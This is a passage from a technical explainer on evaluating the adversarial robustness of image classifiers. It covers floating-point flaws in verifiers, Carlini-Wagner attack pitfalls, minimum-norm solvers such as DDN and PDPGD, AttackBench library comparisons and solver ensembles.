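Randomised smoothing is also vulnerable because the noise is not truly continuous on a computer. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes several simple ways to construct models that receive certificates at chosen points despite nearby adversarial examples.

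A crude example shows how this can happen. Suppose the computer can draw only noise values that are multiples of 0.1. A pixel at 0.50 then always becomes a multiple of 0.1, such as 0.40 or 0.70, while a pixel at 0.53 becomes a value such as 0.43 or 0.73. A base classifier that reads the second decimal can therefore give one label to all noisy copies of the first image and another label to all noisy copies of the second. With 100,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, both images get a certified radius of 1.91, although they are only 0.03 apart. Real floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced, but there are still only finitely many of them. Voráček and Hein also give a sound procedure, which adds negligible overhead for image classification.

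### Networks designed to deceive a verifier

Rounding errors are more dangerous when the attacker also designs the network. For instance, a company might accept a network from an outside supplier only if a verifier certifies it. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2020), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks to make an exact verifier issue false certificates. Jia and Rinard did the same with CROWN, a verifier that uses linear relaxation, by choosing both the architecture and the weights.

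A network can hide a switch that depends only on the order of additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{17} + 1) - 10^{17}$ gives 0, because the 1 is too small to change the larger number, but $(10^{17} - 10^{17}) + 1$ gives 1. A network can contain this sum and change its behaviour depending on the result. The verifier may add the numbers in one order and the deployed network in the other.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the network's exact mathematical output, from practical soundness, where it correctly bounds what the deployed computer produces. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations and behave differently when deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

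Interval arithmetic can provide theoretical soundness (bounds that contain the network's exact output) without practical soundness (bounds that contain the deployed network's floating-point output). This limits what Jin and colleagues' remedy can guarantee. Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

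An attack can expose a false certificate only if it finds an adversarial example, and a designer can make that very hard. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues avoid the search by using a benchmark of networks with hidden counterexamples. The tester already knows the counterexamples, so a verifier that claims there are none must be wrong.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

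A certificate can also be correct and still mislead. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a dog so much that the classifier labels 99% of its noisy copies "cat". With $\sigma = 0.5$, the changed picture gets a certified radius of about 1.16. The certificate correctly guarantees that the smoothed classifier labels every picture within that radius "cat", but not that "cat" is the right label or that the picture is unaltered.

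In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and colleagues made large changes to images so that they received wrong labels with valid-looking certificates. The changes were far outside the certified radius of the original image, so the theorem still held. A tester shouldn't count such images as false certificates, but they do show that a system can't use a large radius as evidence that an input is genuine. Cullen and colleagues make the same point, and their attack keeps only adversarial examples that have a certificate of their own.

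The changed image's certificate can still reveal an error. If two images have different labels and both certificates are correct, their certified regions can't overlap, because any image in the overlap would need both labels. The distance between them must therefore be at least the sum of their radii. Suppose the original has a radius of 1.16 and an adversarial example 1.5 away has a radius of 0.5. The radii sum to 1.66, which is more than 1.5, so at least one of the certificates is false, even though the adversarial example lies outside the original image's certified radius.

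## How close the attack comes to the minimum, and when to use another solver

Every distance from the Carlini-Wagner attack is an upper bound on the true minimum, provided that the label changed and the tester measured the distance correctly. Exact solvers can check how loose the bound is, but only on small networks. On larger ones, a tester has to rule out mistakes in the run and then see whether another attack finds a closer adversarial example.

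### How a run fails

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates failures caused by the model's loss surface, such as masked gradients, from failures of the attack's own optimisation. Mistakes in settings and code belong with the attack's failures, and they usually leave a trace:

| Mistake | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| Too few values of $c$ | Failures that disappear when the search continues to larger values |
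| One fixed $c$ for all images | Many failures, or distances that shrink when $c$ is lowered |
| Probabilities passed as logits | No clean image has a margin above 1 |
| Wrong pixel scale | Accuracy on clean images differs from the model's known accuracy |
| Last result returned instead of the best | Reported failures on images that an earlier step had broken |

In the earlier worked example, the search first succeeded with its fifth value of $c$, so a search limited to four values would have reported that image as robust.

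A fixed $c$ is worse because the best value varies between images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports that the best $c$ on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than attacks on ordinary ones. If a tester reuses a $c$ chosen on an undefended network to attack a defended one, the attack may fail more often for that reason alone, which would make the defence look better than it is.

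An attack that receives probabilities can never reach the lead that $\kappa = 5$ requires, because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It therefore reports failure even on images whose label has changed. With $\kappa = 0$ it can succeed, but the loss is nearly flat around most clean images.

A wrong pixel scale can make a model look far too weak. If the network expects values from 0 to 255 and the attack supplies values from 0 to 1, every image reaches the network almost black, and most images count as misclassified at distance zero. Measuring distances after the input has been divided by a standard deviation of 0.20 makes the model look too strong, because the distances come out five times too large. To catch both errors, the tester can run clean images through the same code that the attack uses, then recompute the distances from the saved images.

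Returning the last result is a common programming error. *Indicators of Attack Failure* found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) and TorchAttacks. Its indicator for this error is 1 if the final point isn't adversarial but an earlier point on the path was, and 0 otherwise. The same error would seriously weaken the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its search for $c$ keeps trying values close to those where the attack fails, as in the last run of the worked example.

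Some attack failures appear only when the tester compares two runs. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests attacks with a fixed $L_1$ budget, with and without a cap on the change to any one coordinate. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap can't raise the true success rate. But on one ImageNet model, Auto-PGD succeeded on 67.25% of images with a cap of 4/255 and on 63.50% without a cap, so the uncapped run had missed adversarial examples that were within its limits.

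Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping the finished perturbation instead of enforcing the cap during the run. Enforcing it during the run kept the attack's success rate up to 88 percentage points higher. A tester who clips a finished Carlini-Wagner example to fit a budget can expect a similar loss, so the clipped image's failure to fool the model is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### What a shorter search costs

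The original schedule is so long that many testers cut it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* measured the effect on 1,000 images per dataset and introduced a faster solver called DDN (decoupled direction and norm). The short Carlini-Wagner runs had 100 steps in total, and a grid search chose their learning rate and $c$ separately for each dataset. These are the mean untargeted $L_2$ distances, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

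| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of $c$, up to 10,000 steps each | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 values, 25 steps each | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1 value, 100 steps | 1.592 (99.4%) | 0.173 (99.8%) | 0.986 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 (99.6%) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

The short runs increased the distance by 12% to 25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and at least doubled it on ImageNet. They did even worse on hard targets, succeeding on only 31.7% of MNIST images when the attack used one value of $c$ and targeted the least likely class. The mean distance there was 2.61, close to the full schedule's 2.54, because it excluded the 68.3% of images on which the attack failed.

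DDN with 1,000 steps beat the full Carlini-Wagner schedule on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and came within 2% of it on MNIST. On the 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took about 1.6 hours and Carlini-Wagner took more than 35. DDN also rounded its images to 256 levels at every step, which is a small handicap.

The same paper ran the full Carlini-Wagner schedule, DDN and DeepFool on defended networks and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. The next table shows how much the mean distances for Carlini-Wagner and DDN exceeded the mean distance for those closest examples.

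| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with PGD | 23.0% | 9.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with DDN | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with DDN | 3.1% | 1.1% |

These percentages understate the true error, since the closest of three results is only an upper bound on the minimum distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack did better than DDN on both undefended networks but worse on all four defended ones. On the MNIST network trained with PGD, accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.5 was 73.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 69.9% under DDN and 67.3% under the three attacks combined. An attack that is nearly exact on an undefended network can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

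### What the newer solvers change

Newer minimum-norm attacks adjust either the size of the perturbation or the weight of the loss during the run, so they do not need to restart the optimisation for each value of $c$.

DDN has no weight at all. Each step consists of the following operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a fixed length and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the previous image was adversarial, reduce the allowed length $\varepsilon$ by 5%; otherwise increase it by 5%.
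3. Rescale the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The gradient affects only the perturbation's direction, and whether the perturbation grows or shrinks depends only on the label. In the earlier example, the boundary was at a distance of 2. DDN starts with $\varepsilon = 1$ and reaches 2.08 after 15 increases, which changes the label. It then alternates between failure and success. One decrease and one increase multiply the length by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so each success is slightly closer than the last. After 45 steps in total, the attack has found an adversarial example at a distance of 2.002.

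DDN uses cross-entropy, so a saturated softmax can stop DDN just as it stops PGD, unless the tester rescales the logits or replaces the loss.

FMN (fast minimum-norm) also adapts the radius during the run, and it supports $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues use its rule in a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands. The changes become smaller as the run proceeds. Their version chooses the first radius by treating the margin as linear:

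$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|\nabla\,\text{margin}\|_q}$$

As in the Lipschitz certificate, the gradient norm in the denominator depends on the distance measure. For $L_\infty$ it is the sum of absolute values, so a margin of 4 with gradient (3, 1) gives a first radius of 4/4 = 1. The gradient is taken at a single point, so this radius is only a starting guess.

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) keeps a weight on the loss but treats it as a second variable, called a dual variable. The perturbation moves to lower the objective, while the weight $\lambda$ rises as long as the image is still classified correctly:

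$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(\lambda + \eta \cdot \text{margin},\ 0)$$

In the example, the margin was $4 - 2\delta_1$, and for a given weight $\lambda$ the perturbation settled at $\delta_1 = \lambda$. With $\eta = 0.25$ and a starting weight of 0, the weight becomes 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct value of 2. The real attack changes the weight before the perturbation has settled.

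The word "proximal" refers to how PDPGD handles the distance. For $L_1$, the proximal step shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that to zero. If the amount is 0.1, changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This avoids using the gradient of the $L_1$ distance, which has a sharp corner at zero. PDGD, a related attack for $L_2$, uses ordinary gradient steps because the squared distance is smooth.

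ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, also updates the weight during the run and adds a penalty that grows faster than the margin. In the standard form of this method, the example's objective is

$$\delta_1^2 + \lambda m + \tfrac{1}{2} m^2, \qquad m = 4 - 2\delta_1$$

and each update adds $m$ to $\lambda$. The perturbation then settles at 1.33, 1.78, 1.93 and 1.98 after successive updates. The squared term makes the approach faster without requiring a very large weight.

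FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface, steps to it and pulls the result back towards the original image. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves along the boundary to reduce the distance, so it depends on finding a suitable starting image.

### AttackBench: 102 implementations under one limit

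Comparisons between attacks often give them different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave 102 implementations the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. It tested only untargeted attacks, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, it searched for the smallest successful $\varepsilon$ in ten trials within the same limit.

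Their score, called optimality, compares an attack's robustness curve with the curve from the closest example that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. The definition uses the areas under the curves and amounts to

$$\frac{\sum_i \max(\varepsilon_0 - d_i,\ 0)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^{\text{best}})}$$

where the sums cover the images that the model classifies correctly, $d_i$ is the attack's distance and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest of the best distances. Suppose the best distances for four images are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6. Its optimality is $(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0)$, or 81%. An attack can succeed on every image and still score close to zero if its distances are large.

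For $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD scored highest, at 92.9% each, followed by targeted Auto-PGD (92.2%), PDGD (91.7%) and FMN (90.8%). DDN also came first on ImageNet. Auto-PGD's result shows that a good fixed-budget attack with a search over $\varepsilon$ can compete with attacks designed to find the minimum. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient and reduce the step size during the run, and only a few use Adam.

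ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst for $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, averaging 86.2% success and 62.5% optimality. The version in AdvLib (Adversarial Library) averaged 63.0% optimality, but ranged from 0.6% on one adversarially trained model to 94.9% on another. It succeeded on every image for both models, so the difference doesn't appear in its success rate.

All these results are for a shortened Carlini-Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues cut the search to fit within a limit of 2,000 passes, whereas the default schedule needs up to 180,000. Their ranking is a good guide for a tester with about 1,000 gradient steps per image, but it doesn't show how the full attack would rank.

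### The same attack in five libraries

The appendix of *AttackBench* lists results for five libraries' implementations of the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack. C1 is an undefended CIFAR-10 model, C2 has certified training, and C4 uses the defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. C3 and C5 use different forms of adversarial training. Each cell gives the success rate and then the optimality, as percentages.

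| Library | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 100 / 96.0 | 88.1 / 58.2 | 100 / 81.3 | 94.8 / 79.0 | 99.9 / 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 100 / 95.8 | 99.6 / 58.3 | 100 / 77.0 | 99.3 / 67.3 | 100 / 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 100 / 95.5 | 76.3 / 44.0 | 100 / 95.2 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 99.2 / 95.5 |
| ART | 99.5 / 84.8 | 71.5 / 46.6 | 99.4 / 88.6 | 36.9 / 58.0 | 61.2 / 68.8 |
| TorchAttacks | 100 / 65.3 | 73.1 / 60.3 | 100 / 44.8 | 51.4 / 69.3 | 72.9 / 84.4 |
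| Best attack of any kind | 100 / 98.9 | 100 / 88.7 | 100 / 98.0 | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 98.4 |

The three best versions are within about four points of the best attack on C1 and C5, despite the short schedule, but no version is within 28 points of the best attack on C2. This may be because certified training limits how fast the margin can fall, so the attack needs a larger $c$, which a short search may not reach.

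The success rates look better than they are because they include images that the model got wrong from the start. TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD reveals how many there were. On C2 and C4 it made one forward pass and no backward pass per image, so it can't have changed anything, yet its success rate was 61.0% on C2 and 34.5% on C4. Subtracting these images leaves the share of correctly classified images that each Carlini-Wagner version broke:

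| Library | C2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 99% | 99% |
| AdvLib | 69% | 92% |
| CleverHans | 39% | 39% |
| TorchAttacks | 31% | 26% |
| ART | 27% | 4% |

On C4, ART's version of the attack found almost no adversarial examples, while Foolbox's version found one for nearly every image. Neither version had a distance limit, so every failure was due to the search.

The published optimality scores for the same Auto-PGD entry don't match the formula. An attack that changes no image should score zero, but this one has 59.6% on C2 and 56.1% on C4, so the tables must handle failures in some other way. Optimality is therefore hard to interpret for any entry with a low success rate, including several Carlini-Wagner entries. Foolbox's version succeeded on at least 99.3% of images on every model, so it avoids this problem. Its average optimality over the five models is 78.6%, compared with 92.9%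 for DDN.

The pass counts explain some of the differences between libraries. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately and used about three backward passes for each forward pass, so its allowance covered fewer than 500 steps. TorchAttacks stopped after about 200 steps on C1 and left most of its allowance unused. CleverHans used the full 1,000 steps on all five models.

C4 also shows that a solver's result can depend strongly on the type of defence. FAB and DeepFool succeeded on more than 90% of its images in most versions, but their optimality was below 2%. Both attacks use the local gradient to extrapolate to a flat boundary, so they probably move much too far when a model's gradient changes abruptly. Even the best attack's optimality of 95.8% is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, and the benchmark allowed far less computation than Tramèr and colleagues needed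 to break this type of defence.

The Brendel-Bethge attack ranked near the bottom, but Foolbox's version made no backward passes on C1, C2 or C4, apparently because it never found a starting image. Its rank is therefore weak evidence about the method itself.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the same benchmark and warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. Their main example is Auto-PGD for $L_1$, whose optimality was 90.9% in one version and 26% in ART. They attribute the higher figure to AdvLib, but *AttackBench* reports it for the original code. ART's version ran five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the search could reach smaller budgets.

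The default loss can matter just as much. For $L_2$ on ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD had an optimality of 95.9% with the DLR loss, while the original code had 36.2% with cross-entropy. *AttackBench* also records the best example an attack found at any step, even if the library returns another one. A user who runs the library directly may therefore get worse results than those in the benchmark.

### Combining solvers

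No attack in *AttackBench* matched the best distance on every image, which suggests using several. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm solvers: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, their own version of Auto-PGD, and σ-zero, which is designed for $L_0$. They didn't include the Carlini-Wagner attack, so their study can't show whether it would improve the ensembles.

They started with no attacks and repeatedly added passes where these gave the largest gain in optimality per pass. The choices were more steps for one solver, a random restart, or a run aimed at a particular wrong class. They used 17 models to build the ensembles and 13 others to test them, and stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. These are the resulting $L_2$ ensembles, with restarts and targeted runs included:

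| Solver | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |

DDN led the $L_2$ ranking in *AttackBench* but received no passes in the $L_2$ ensemble. An ensemble benefits from a solver that succeeds where the others do badly, so the best single solver may add little. For $L_\infty$, the 4,000-pass ensemble used 3,200 passes for Auto-PGD and 800 for FMN.

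Scionis and colleagues compared the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The first row of results is based on the whole robustness curve, and the other rows are based on accuracy at the standard budget.

| Comparison | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
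| Mean reduction in accuracy compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | −0.2 points |

The comparison of whole curves slightly favours the ensembles. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so it was run at ten budgets and the results were joined with straight lines. Where the true curve bends upwards, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The best distances also came from the solvers that make up the ensembles.

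The comparison at the standard budget has neither problem. The ensembles were better for $L_2$, with a drop from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model, but AutoAttack remained slightly better for $L_\infty$. The number of passes AutoAttack used per image for one budget varied from 192 to 7,006 across the test models, because it stops once it breaks an image. An ensemble always uses its full allowance of passes and returns the whole curve.

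The three ensembles are nested, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue later. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its 4,000-pass curve is already below an established defence's 12,000-pass curve, since more passes can only lower the new curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and if its gradients are misleading, its true curve could be below the new defence's. They acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts.

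### Choosing a solver and reporting the curve

The evidence supports the following procedure for a differentiable image classifier:

1. Run clean images through the attack's code and check the accuracy, the pixel range and the size of the logits.
2. Choose the distance, then a solver that does well on it. DDN and Auto-PGD are good first choices for $L_2$, Auto-PGD for $L_\infty$, PDPGD for $L_1$ and σ-zero for $L_0$. Auto-PGD needs a search over $\varepsilon$ unless it is the minimum-norm version.
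3. Add a second solver with a different loss. For $L_2$, this can be the Carlini-Wagner attack with a full search for $c$, particularly if cross-entropy gives zero gradients. Its objective is also convenient when the attack needs a detector term or a confidence $\kappa$ for transfer.
4. For each image, keep the closest adversarial example from all runs, and check its label and distance on the saved file.
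5. Repeat a sample of images with ten times as many steps. If the distances still shrink noticeably, extend the run on the whole test set.
6. If an attack without a distance limit fails on some images, or the solvers disagree widely, look for masked gradients and adapt the attack to the defence.

The fourth step can change the result considerably. Suppose two solvers return these distances for five images:

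| Image | Solver A | Solver B | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Failed | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two solvers together give a robust accuracy of 20%, although each alone gives 40%, so their matching results don't confirm each other. The report should plot the curve from the last column, starting at the clean accuracy, and state how many images each solver failed on.

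A curve for one distance shouldn't be used in place of curves for the others. Scionis and colleagues ranked models by the area under each curve, and the CIFAR-10 model that came first for $L_\infty$ was sixteenth of twenty for $L_2$.

Readers also need the settings to judge how close the curve may be to the true one. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, these are the library and its version, the loss, $\kappa$, the first value of $c$, the number of $c$ values tried, the steps per value, the learning rate, the restarts and the early-stopping rule. Papers vary in how much of this they report. The DDN paper states the number of $c$ values and steps, and the grid from which it chose the other settings. Cullen and colleagues list the values of $c$ they tried on smoothed classifiers. *AttackBench* gives the total number of passes but not how it divided them between values of $c$ and steps, so a reader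 can't reproduce its shortened attack from the paper alone.
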